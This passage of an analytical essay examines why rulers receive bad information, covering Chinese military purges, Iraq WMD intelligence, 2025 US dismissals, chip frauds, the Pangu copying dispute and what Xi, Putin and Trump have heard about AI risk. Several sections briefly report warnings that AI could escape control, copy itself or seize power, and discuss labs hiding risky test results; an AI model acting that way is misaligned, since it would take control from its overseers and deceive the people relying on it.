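The commission had seven members in 2022, and these removals left Xi with one colleague on it, Zhang Shengmin, a political officer who had helped run the purges. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's latest annual report on China lists 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, of whom 29 were senior operational commanders. They include two former commanders of the Eastern Theatre, which would carry out an attack on Taiwan.

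Xi may be correcting corrupt reporting. In the years before he took power, senior generals sold promotions, and an officer who has bought his post has good reason to hide his unit's poor condition. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had linked the Rocket Force purge to corruption so severe that some missiles contained water instead of fuel. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but if anything like it was true, Xi had been misinformed about his missiles and was right to dismiss the people responsible.

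Mattingly's later work gives this reading some support. In the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, he studied more than 12,000 appointments and found that a career tie to a general on the Central Military Commission strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, but mattered much less under Xi. Xi may have broken up the networks in which generals protected their clients from scrutiny, but he may equally have only taken control of promotions himself.

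On the other reading, the purges will silence the people who report to Xi. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who both fought against Vietnam, were two of the last senior officers with combat experience. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining Xi's authority as chairman, a charge of disloyalty. Xi had promoted many of the men he purged, so other officers know his favour does not protect them. A new commander who thinks an invasion of Taiwan would fail has to guess whether Xi would treat that opinion as useful or disloyal.

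Mitter and Li (2026) accept that removing Zhang may be destabilizing, even self-defeating, in the short term, but they object to treating every purge as a sign of weakness. Younger generals are replacing the purged ones, and Xi may hear more from them than from men who had been hiding fraud for years.

Both readings can be correct, since officers may have lied about their missiles and their successors may be afraid to tell Xi about other problems. The early dismissals in the Rocket Force fit the first reading better, and the removal of Zhang and Liu fits the second. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know whether Xi punished officers for false reports or for accurate but unwelcome ones, and China has not published those reports. Officers have the same difficulty, and if they can't tell what their colleagues did wrong, even a sincere campaign against corruption may frighten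 honest officers.

### American intelligence on Iraqi weapons

Analysts in a democracy can make very large mistakes even when they don't fear prison. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged, over a dissent from the State Department's analysts, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Saddam's officials had encouraged this belief by behaving as if they had something to hide. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

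The commission found no evidence that political pressure had produced the error. Analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons all denied changing a judgment because of pressure. The commission blamed a shortage of intelligence and poor analysis of what there was. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. Intelligence officials did not pass serious doubts about him on to policymakers.

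The commission did acknowledge that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. It also had no authority to investigate how the Bush administration used the intelligence. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that the administration's obvious wish for war influenced analysts, perhaps without their noticing. The commission asked analysts whether anyone had pressed them, and it could easily have missed this kind of influence that way. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts who want to look well informed report what everybody already expects, even if nobody orders them to.

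These findings support the view that democratic leaders can also be badly advised. Democracy made more difference to how much became known afterwards. About two years after the invasion, the commission had read the agencies' files, questioned their analysts and published most of its conclusions. Historians obtained the corresponding Iraqi files only because a foreign army captured them.

### Two dismissals in 2025

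Elected leaders can also dismiss people whose reports they dislike. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the American economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said she had rigged the figures to make him look bad, but offered no evidence. His advisers said the size of the revisions had damaged trust in the figures.

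The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that the commissioner does not see the figures until her staff have finished them. If Beach is right, McEntarfer could not have rigged the figures in the way Trump described.

Three weeks later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency had estimated that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump was saying that they had obliterated it. The agency called its estimate preliminary and expressed low confidence in it, and the White House called it flatly wrong. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse, but the Pentagon gave no detailed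 reason for the dismissal. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

Hegseth may have had other reasons for dismissing Kruse, but an analyst who saw both dismissals might reasonably expect bad news to get his superior fired, and his superior might expect the same. They would still risk much less than an Iraqi general did. McEntarfer and Kruse remained free, their defenders spoke openly, and McEntarfer's successor needed the Senate's approval. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E. J. Antoni, after two months.

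Nobody has shown that either agency has since changed a finding to please the president. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics did so, economists could check its figures against private payroll data and state tax records. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a softened estimate of the damage to an underground nuclear site, because most of the evidence is secret and few of them can judge it.

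## What scientists and AI laboratories gain by overstating progress and understating risk

Few people can judge a claim about a new technology, and those who can are often the scientists whose funding depends on it. Saddam Hussein's weapons scientists promised him impossible weapons partly to get money and cars. Scientists may mislead a ruler this way even when they do not fear him, if he rewards visible progress and cannot see the risks.

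### Rewards for measurable work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers whose employer can measure only some of their duties. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, which gives them reason to work harder on what the test covers and to neglect students' curiosity and clear writing. Some teachers may also cheat to raise the scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

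The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose a ruler wants a system that is both powerful and safe. He can score its power with standard tests, known as benchmarks, but he has no comparable score for safety. The laboratory's director is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them between power and safety. The value of his work to the ruler is the hours spent on power multiplied by the hours spent on safety, so his work is worthless if he neglects either.

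- **Fixed salary:** the ruler asks the director to divide his time equally, and he does. The value is 20 × 20 = 400.
- **Salary plus a bonus for benchmark scores:** every hour on safety now costs the director some of his bonus, so he spends none. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 60 hours, the value is 60 × 0 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the task nobody can measure is essential, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage. The result is this stark because they assume the worker can switch freely between tasks and has no preference between them. Real engineers may care about safety for its own sake. Work on one task can also make the other easier, in which case the best contract in their model has larger bonuses. For example, research that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful, whereas research on how criminals might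 misuse the system is less likely to raise its benchmark scores.

The two economists also suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. A laboratory could follow this advice by setting up a safety team whose pay does not depend on new products. But the team may still report to an executive whose pay does, and the model doesn't cover whether he would pass on the team's findings.

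Holmstrom and Milgrom focus mainly on effort and mention false reporting only briefly, but lies about progress and lies about risk also differ in how likely they are to be exposed. Suppose a laboratory gains 100 in funding from a false claim and loses 300 if the lie is exposed. If it announces a false breakthrough and a customer has a 50 percent chance of finding out, its expected loss is 150, which is more than it gains. If it hides a danger that has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident and exposing the lie, its expected loss is only 15. The penalty would have to exceed 2,000 to deter this second lie, and a penalty that large would also frighten scientists who had made honest mistakes.

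### The Hanxin chip

A false claim is harder to sustain when the investor, the customer and the inspector are different people, because each has his own reason to check it. When the state is all three, an official who discovers a fraud may have to report that his own office funded and approved it. Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* quotes a veteran investor as saying that when Chinese local governments find fraud in chip projects, they "swallow their pride, absorb the losses, and stop talking about it".

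In 2003 Chen Jin, a computer engineer who had worked for Motorola in Texas, announced that his team at Shanghai Jiaotong University had created the Hanxin, one of China's first homegrown digital signal processing chips. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) reports that he received a post as dean, his own research institute and a huge grant from Beijing. Months later the science ministry announced two more of his chips. The government said its own appraisers had tested them. But the original Hanxin was a Motorola chip with the markings sanded off, and Semiconductor Digest (2006) reports that the government later admitted none of the chips could do what Chen had claimed.

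People who had worked with Chen exposed him. In December 2005 one or more of them wrote to the government, and the accusations soon appeared on the internet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* suggests that the assistant who published them was afraid of being implicated, so fear, which usually keeps subordinates quiet, may have made this one speak. A government investigation found "serious falsification and fraud", according to South China Morning Post's *Mainland chip exposed as a fake*, and the university dismissed Chen on 12 May 2006.

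Beijing acted within five months of the letters. By then, though, Chen had been collecting honours for more than two years, and it was still unclear how he had deceived so many experts from government and industry. The appraisers may have been careless rather than complicit.

### The failed chip factory in Wuhan

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) was founded in 2017 to make some of China's most advanced chips. Its founder promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of the company, and the government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district paid 200 million for the rest. According to Gan, who summarizes an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, the founder's money never arrived, while the district government invested another 8 billion. The founder called himself Cao Shan and claimed to be a vice-president of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chip maker, which officials could have disproved by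 calling the company. His real name was Bao Enbao, he had only finished primary school, and he had taken his false name from his family's driver.

HSMC did have some real assets. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a respected former TSMC executive, to run the company, and bought an advanced machine for printing circuits on silicon from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. But in January 2020 it mortgaged the machine for 580 million yuan without telling Chiang, who resigned that June.

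Officials exaggerated too. Hubei province listed the factory among its key construction projects. In July 2020 the Wuhan government reported that HSMC's machine was the only one in mainland China that could make 7-nanometre chips, which no mainland company was yet selling. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) calls this misleading and cites an industry source who said another Chinese company had about ten such machines. The city may have repeated what HSMC told it, but it had little reason to question a claim that made its project look good.

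Unpaid builders had already made the trouble hard to hide in January 2020, when they stormed the district government's offices to demand 50 million yuan in wages. That July, district officials announced that the project could not continue. About 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan had never arrived. HSMC closed in June 2021 without commercially producing any chips, according to Fortune (2024).

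The central government lost less than the local governments because HSMC never completed the land purchase and environmental reports for its second phase, so it did not qualify for national funding. These requirements covered only paperwork, but they still worked better than the judgment of officials who could not tell whether the company could make chips.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

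In late June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, which China needs because the United States restricts sales of the best American ones. On 4 July an unidentified person or group called HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which claimed that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen 2.5-14B, a model by its Chinese rival Alibaba. Nobody has proved fraud in this case.

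A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training. HonestAGI argued that the statistical pattern of these numbers survives very long further training and so can be used to identify where a model came from. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology site TMTPost, reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns in one part of the two models. HonestAGI also found a notice in Huawei's code that assigned the copyright to Alibaba's Qwen team.

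Huawei's laboratory replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). It also said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. The copyright notice fits this explanation, since such licences often require companies that reuse the code to keep the notice. The correlation is harder to explain, but it is weaker evidence if unrelated models often match as closely. For some layers, HonestAGI illustrated normal variation with only one pair of models, both Alibaba's.

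The accusers are also hard to assess, because several are unidentified and may be repeating one another. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the analysis has disappeared from GitHub, which hosted it. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) records a similar claim by a former employee. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* adds that anonymous internal posts later alleged that Huawei had continued training its competitors' models.

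If the allegation is true, anyone who relied on Huawei's claim would overestimate what Ascend chips can do. Chinese officials want these chips to succeed, and government bodies are among Pangu's main users, so the state has reason to welcome the claim and to check it.

### Russian robots

Russia's best-known robot embarrassments are weaker evidence. In December 2018 the state television channel Rossiya 24 showed "Boris the Robot" dancing at a youth forum and presented him as one of the most advanced robots in the world. Boris was a man in a 250,000-rouble costume, but no scientist had lied to anyone. According to Meduza's *Russian state news network mistakes a guy in a costume* (2018), the organizers had not tried to pass him off as real, and the channel later called its report playful.

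In August 2022 a little-known company called Machine Intellect showed a robot dog carrying an anti-tank rocket launcher at Russia's annual arms fair, and the state news agency RIA Novosti published a demonstration. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the robot closely resembled a Chinese companion robot that sells for $2,700. The company did not comment on the similarity, and told RIA Novosti that the robot looked like a dog because of "bionics". Arming a cheap foreign robot can be sensible, but an official who thought this one was a Russian invention would have overestimated his country's engineers.

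The humanoid robot Aidol fell over on a Moscow stage in November 2025, shortly after walking on. Its developer blamed the dim lighting. Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) says that the head of a Russian technology coalition had already warned that the developers had invested little in its ability to walk. Semafor's *Russian robot’s viral tumble shows messy reality of humanoids* (2025) describes the robot as impressive anyway and reports that the company says it has no government money, so the fall reveals little about state funding. It does show why a ruler should prefer a live demonstration to a written report.

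### Treason charges against hypersonics scientists

Russian scientists can also be punished for openness. Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, who worked on very fast missiles at a research institute in Siberia, were arrested on suspicion of treason in 2022 and 2023 and accused of giving China secret data. Shiplyuk, the institute's director, said that what he had told Chinese colleagues at a conference was already online, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. A court sentenced him to 15 years in a penal colony, The Insider reports.

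T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* lists ten physicists in such cases since an earlier prosecution, seven of them aged 63 to 79 when arrested. The human rights group Memorial cites a letter in which the Siberian scientists' colleagues blamed the charges on conference talks, international projects and journal articles, all normal parts of a scientist's job. Reuters' *Russia says hypersonic missile scientists face ‘very serious’ treason accusations* quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying the case was a matter for the security services.

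The institute warned in July 2022 that the prosecutions were causing an "unprecedented outflow of young scientists" and making those who stayed less motivated, according to JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022). In May 2023 its staff wrote, "We simply don't understand how to continue our craft," according to The Moscow Times' *3 Russian Hypersonic Missile Scientists Jailed for Treason, Colleagues Say* (2023).

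The scientists were charged over contact with foreigners, not for giving the Kremlin bad news. The charges may still make advice worse, because foreign specialists are among the few people who can find mistakes in such work, and a scientist who stops showing it to them is less likely to learn that he is wrong. He may also hesitate to write down a weapon's faults if he cannot tell which documents might later be used against him. But fear had not silenced everyone at the institute, whose staff publicly defended their colleagues even after the director's arrest.

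### Private laboratories in China and the United States

Most of China's leading AI laboratories belong to private companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, so they do not depend on the state for all their money. Their customers can leave, and their competitors would gain by exposing a false claim. Their owners also have a reputation to protect. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that people take better care of an asset if they own it, and a company's reputation is an asset that belongs to its owners.

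Private ownership protects better against false claims of progress than against hidden risks. A rival would gladly reveal that a competitor had faked a benchmark score, but it might keep quiet about a danger that its own model shared. A company's owners also would not bear all the harm an accident did to other people. And private companies still sell to the state. ETO cites a count of at least 196 government and enterprise projects using DeepSeek in the first half of 2025. HSMC was 90 percent private on paper but depended on public money.

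American companies face similar temptations. They can raise more money if investors think their systems are powerful, and may avoid regulation if officials think the same systems are harmless. Making both claims at once is difficult because investors and officials can compare them. A company that says its system will soon replace most programmers will struggle to argue that the system could not help a criminal write malicious software. A company might even exaggerate a danger, since a dangerous system also sounds powerful. Officials therefore cannot correct for a company's bias by assuming that every risk is worse than the company admits.

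### How outsiders found out

| Case | Who challenged the claim | Time before the public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Hanxin chip | People who had worked with Chen | More than two years |
| HSMC | Unpaid builders, then journalists | About two years |
| Pangu (disputed) | An anonymous analyst | About a week |
| Armed robot dog | Investigative journalists | About a day |

Outsiders challenged claims fastest when they could examine the product. Journalists needed only pictures to challenge the claim about the robot dog, and anyone could download Pangu's parameters. The challenge to Hanxin took much longer, probably because few people outside Chen's team and the state's appraisers could test the chips properly.

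Outsiders can also test a published AI model for dangerous behaviour, but they depend on a laboratory's staff to tell them about the dangers of unpublished models and what went wrong during training. The other channels are less useful for hidden risks. HSMC's builders protested because they had not been paid, but when a laboratory hides a worrying test result, nobody is left unpaid and so has that reason to protest.

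China's business press investigated HSMC in detail, but only after the project was in trouble. In 2025 China introduced immunity for people who report disease outbreaks, but this would not help an engineer who reported a dangerous AI model. In Russia, the government has labelled The Moscow Times a "foreign agent", and The Insider, which helped to expose the robot dog, works from abroad. A Russian engineer who gave either outlet evidence of a fault in a military AI system could face the same charge as Shiplyuk.

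## What national leaders have been told about the dangers of AI

Some scientists can warn a government without going through a laboratory's managers, because officials invite them to speak. Their warning then has to reach the leader himself, not just his staff. He may repeat it in public, and his government may change its policy. Briefings are usually private, so outsiders often know what a leader said without knowing who told him. He may also repeat a warning he doesn't believe, or change policy for some other reason.

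### Two lectures to the Chinese Politburo

The Politburo, the roughly two dozen most senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, regularly hears lectures from specialists. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured it on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. State media published Xi Jinping's remarks on both occasions but not the lectures, so it is unclear whether either lecturer discussed the dangers of AI.

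In 2018 Xi asked for better analysis and prevention of AI's potential risks, and said AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". He used the same three adjectives in 2025, after systems such as ChatGPT had appeared and many scientists had become much more worried. The repetition is little evidence of whether he had heard their concerns. But that year he also said AI brought risks the world had not faced before, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

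Xi's phrase "safe and controllable" is also ambiguous. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Officials often call a technology controllable if foreigners cannot cut off its supply, and in the same 2025 remarks Xi called for AI chips and basic software that China controls itself. The phrase might mean AI that cannot escape its operators' control, AI that never criticizes the party, or AI that runs on Chinese chips.

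### Whether the party hears its scientists

Three well-connected Chinese scholars, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper plainly warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang was president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue chairs a government committee of experts on AI governance.

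Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, but the published letter praised his teaching and did not discuss AI's dangers. A month later the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy, promised a system for overseeing AI safety. The promise appears in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief and the supervision of food and drugs. That September the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework for AI risks, including the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

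People who think a technocratic party listens to its scientists can point out that some of the same ideas appeared in official documents within about a year of the scholars' published warnings. A revised emergency plan mentioned AI safety in early 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law has called for closer monitoring of AI risks since January 2026. Yao, Zhang and Xue also kept their positions, and they got a hearing that Stalin never gave the geneticists who opposed Lysenko.

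Sceptics reply that the party accepted only the advice that fitted a goal it had already set. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. None of these measures requires anyone to slow down, and the framework is guidance rather than law. The Economist reported in 2024 that the science minister, Yin Hejun, was pressing for faster progress, using an old party argument that development is the greatest source of security. The party does accept burdens on companies when its own authority is at stake. Since August 2023, companies have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment that is largely about what the chatbots say.

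Xi has questioned the rush into AI, but on economic grounds. In July 2025 he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. After that, officials who wanted to please him could safely repeat a worry about waste, but they had no similar sign that he would welcome advice to delay a powerful Chinese model.

The people who write China's technical standards have clearly heard the warning about loss of control, and senior party officials probably have too. It is much less certain that Xi has taken it in. Only a choice between heeding the warning and pursuing China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 would show whether he has, and no public record shows that his advisers have ever asked him to make that choice.

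### Putin's speech of November 2026

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, but that it also brought threats that were hard to predict. In a 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said nobody could stop research on AI, but that states would have to agree on rules once humanity felt threatened, as they had with nuclear weapons.

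He gave a long speech on AI on 26 November 2026, at a conference held by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he now thinks even having the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority.

Much of the danger he described came from abroad. Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) quotes him as saying that outsiders must not be able to "press a button" and stop everything from working. He reminded the audience that foreign partners had left Russia and put its companies in a difficult position. He also said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests those values to millions of people. These are warnings about AI, but they lead to the conclusion that Russia should build more of its own.

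Putin repeated one specialist warning that was not mainly about foreign control. Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов и блокировок* (2026) reports him saying that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. He introduced the warning with "we were just recalling", so somebody had probably raised it with him that day. His spokesman had announced that Putin and the president of Kazakhstan would hear about the main areas of AI before they spoke, according to Vedomosti's *Путин призвал защитить критическую инфраструктуру от инцидентов с ИИ* (2026).

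The same article gives figures from the Russian security company Positive Technologies for July through September. Attempted intrusions that used AI rose about fivefold from the previous quarter, to 1.7 million, and their share of all threats rose from 1.1 to 5.6 percent. These figures imply roughly 30 million attempts in each quarter, so attackers were using AI more but not attacking more often. A company that sells protection has reason to stress the fivefold rise. If Putin heard only that number, he could easily have thought that attacks overall were rising sharply.

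Putin asked officials to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses without excessive bans. He also asked them to define what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may not do without human control, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. The request about agents is the closest he came to the concerns of safety researchers, but he also asked for rules on contracts made with AI and insurance against its mistakes, so he may have been thinking mainly of commerce. A commission he created in February to coordinate the adoption of AI is to revise the national strategy, so the people responsible for spreading the technology will also propose its limits.

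### Gref, the Kovalchuks and the warnings Putin repeats

Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, has known Putin since the 1990s. His bank helped draft Russia's first national AI strategy in 2019 and develops GigaChat, one of the country's main language models. He therefore both advises on AI and sells it, which gives him good reason to encourage Putin's enthusiasm.

Yet Putin also warned about financial risks in the speech. He said that the most advanced models need huge new investments, that their commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects should take this into account (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). Nobody has reported who gave him this idea, but Sberbank would lose money if such loans failed. A self-interested adviser may warn a ruler very well about risks that the adviser would bear.

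The Kovalchuk brothers are also close to Putin. Yuri, the main shareholder of Bank Rossiya, spent much of the pandemic with him, according to the journalist Mikhail Zygar. Mikhail, a physicist, heads the Kurchatov Institute, which had been the scientific supervisor of Chernobyl's reactors. In 2015 he told the upper house of parliament that it was becoming possible to breed a "servant human" with limited self-awareness, and presented this as part of an American plan. Two years later Putin told a youth festival that scientists might soon create a soldier who felt no fear or pain, and that this could be worse than a nuclear bomb.

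Putin may have got this idea elsewhere. If it came from Kovalchuk, then Putin is willing to repeat even a very speculative warning about technology when it comes from a friend and blames a rival. A warning that a Russian AI system might escape its operators' control would blame his own specialists, and no public record shows that anyone has given him such a warning. His advisers may sincerely think the danger is remote, since Russia's models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones.

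### A warning that changed American policy for fifteen months

The United States has a fuller record, although much of it comes from politicians and their aides. In June 2023 President Joe Biden met AI specialists in San Francisco. His aide Bruce Reed later told the Associated Press that fake images of Biden and his dog had impressed and alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. That October, after specialists had warned him and he had repeated their concerns, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The film also seems to have contributed to his decision.

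Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, although a year earlier he had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", mainly because of fake videos. That remark would have been a poor guide to his policy.

Several people around Trump favoured faster development. David Sacks, an investor who became his AI adviser in 2025, wrote that August that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attended Trump's summits with Xi in May and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nvidia earns more when companies build larger AI systems.

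In mid-September, according to Axios, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. After meeting Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. He was responding to growing concern about AI, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies remained free to continue.

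In November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". He added, "We have to be careful. We have to cherish it." VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports these remarks and his promise to oppose any "globalist regulation". He did not explain what the bad elements were, so the remarks do not show which warnings, if any, he had in mind.

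### Warnings to Congress

American specialists can also warn people the president does not control. In public hearings in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it might help many more people to make biological weapons within two or three years. Senator Chuck Schumer also held nine closed meetings that autumn, one partly about "doomsday scenarios". Companies and their critics could speak more freely there, but the public could not compare what they said with their public claims. Neither the hearings nor the meetings led Congress to pass a general law on AI safety.

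On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than people in every field. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. She did not need Trump's approval to do this, whereas no member of Xi's Politburo could safely do the same against Xi's wishes.

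### Is Trump a personalist ruler?

Scholars disagree about how Trump is affecting American government. Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein, in *The Assault on the State* (2024), call his approach patrimonial, meaning that a leader treats the state as his household and fills it with loyal followers. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argued in early 2025 that the United States was moving towards competitive authoritarianism, in which elections remain real but the government uses its power to hamper its opponents. They still expected courts, states and elections to limit him. Kurt Weyland, who studies populist leaders, has put more weight on the strength of American institutions, which he thinks protect democracy from such leaders.

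Trump is not a personalist ruler under a definition that requires that nobody can overrule the leader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from his main budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. His party also suffered losses in the midterm elections of November 2026. But he can dismiss most of his advisers at will, and the dismissals at the labour statistics bureau and the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2025 may have made others more careful. Scholars who study how he treats officials can therefore reasonably reach a different conclusion from those who study what Congress and the courts can stop.

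### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they held their first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Both men are responsible for economic policy, not science. Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

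*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the U.S. and Chinese governments' texts. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* compares what the two governments said about Trump's preferred name for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both governments' accounts of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
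|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Xi seemed to like it | China respects the American wording |
| Military AI | Humans should always be involved, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | AI should remain under human control |

The American account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or he may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent presented as a commitment.

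Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November.

A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other could give each leader a source that his own officials do not control. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the company responsible might hide it from the Chinese government, but the US government could report it. In 2019, China's disease control chief learned of the Wuhan outbreak only through a leak, and a foreign report could similarly reveal what official channels had not. But a leader might dismiss the report because it came from a rival, as Stalin did with accurate British warnings.

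Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He thinks they would probably also need technical staff for this. Without a reporting requirement, each government could share only what its companies chose to disclose or what it found out itself.

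The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", they would never have a problem. Trump has about two years left in office. Officials on either side who doubt that the friendship will last may hesitate to report an embarrassing accident to a future adversary.

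### What leaders' words reveal about their beliefs

A leader can gain from talking about AI's dangers whether or not he believes in them. Xi looks responsible to foreign governments when he calls for human control, and nobody can easily check whether his army complies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which would leave its officers less time to question a machine's recommendation. Putin's talk of foreign "buttons" supports spending on Russian models. Trump can sound careful about AI while still reassuring investors.

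A leader's silence is also hard to interpret, because he may be privately worried but not want to alarm the public or tell a rival that he might slow down. Saddam Hussein's public boasts matched what he told his officers, but historians know this only because they have the recordings.

Better evidence that a leader took a warning seriously would be a decision to give up something he wanted, such as delaying a state-backed model after a scientist explained how it might fail. Biden's 2023 order comes closest because it burdened companies he wanted to succeed, but it only required them to report tests, not to stop development. There is no public record of such a decision by Xi or Putin, and Trump's accord left companies to enforce their own promises.

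No one has published a briefing on loss of control along with one of these three leaders' response to it. The "black October" remark is the clearest case of a personalist ruler hearing a specialist's warning and repeating it. The warning was about criminals and foreign attackers, whom Putin already had good reason to fear.

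## AI systems as advisers to rulers

An AI system has no career to protect and cannot be executed, so it might give a ruler the bad news that people withhold. The political scientist Rory Truex similarly argues that a government that uses machines for surveillance may depend less on officials whose incentives differ from its own, though he considers this explanation incomplete.

### What a machine could do that a minister cannot

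A ruler could give a language model the original reports instead of his officials' summaries. In the Chinese prefecture whose emails leaked, a model with access to the archive could have shown the provincial government the complaints that staff held back.

A machine could also combine evidence that each adviser has reason to keep to himself. In the earlier example, ten advisers with separate sources all predicted an easy war. A machine that read all ten sources could have worked out that a hard war was much more likely. But it cannot use evidence that nobody has recorded. Wuhan's hospitals did not enter their first cases in the national system, so a machine in Beijing monitoring it would have missed them.

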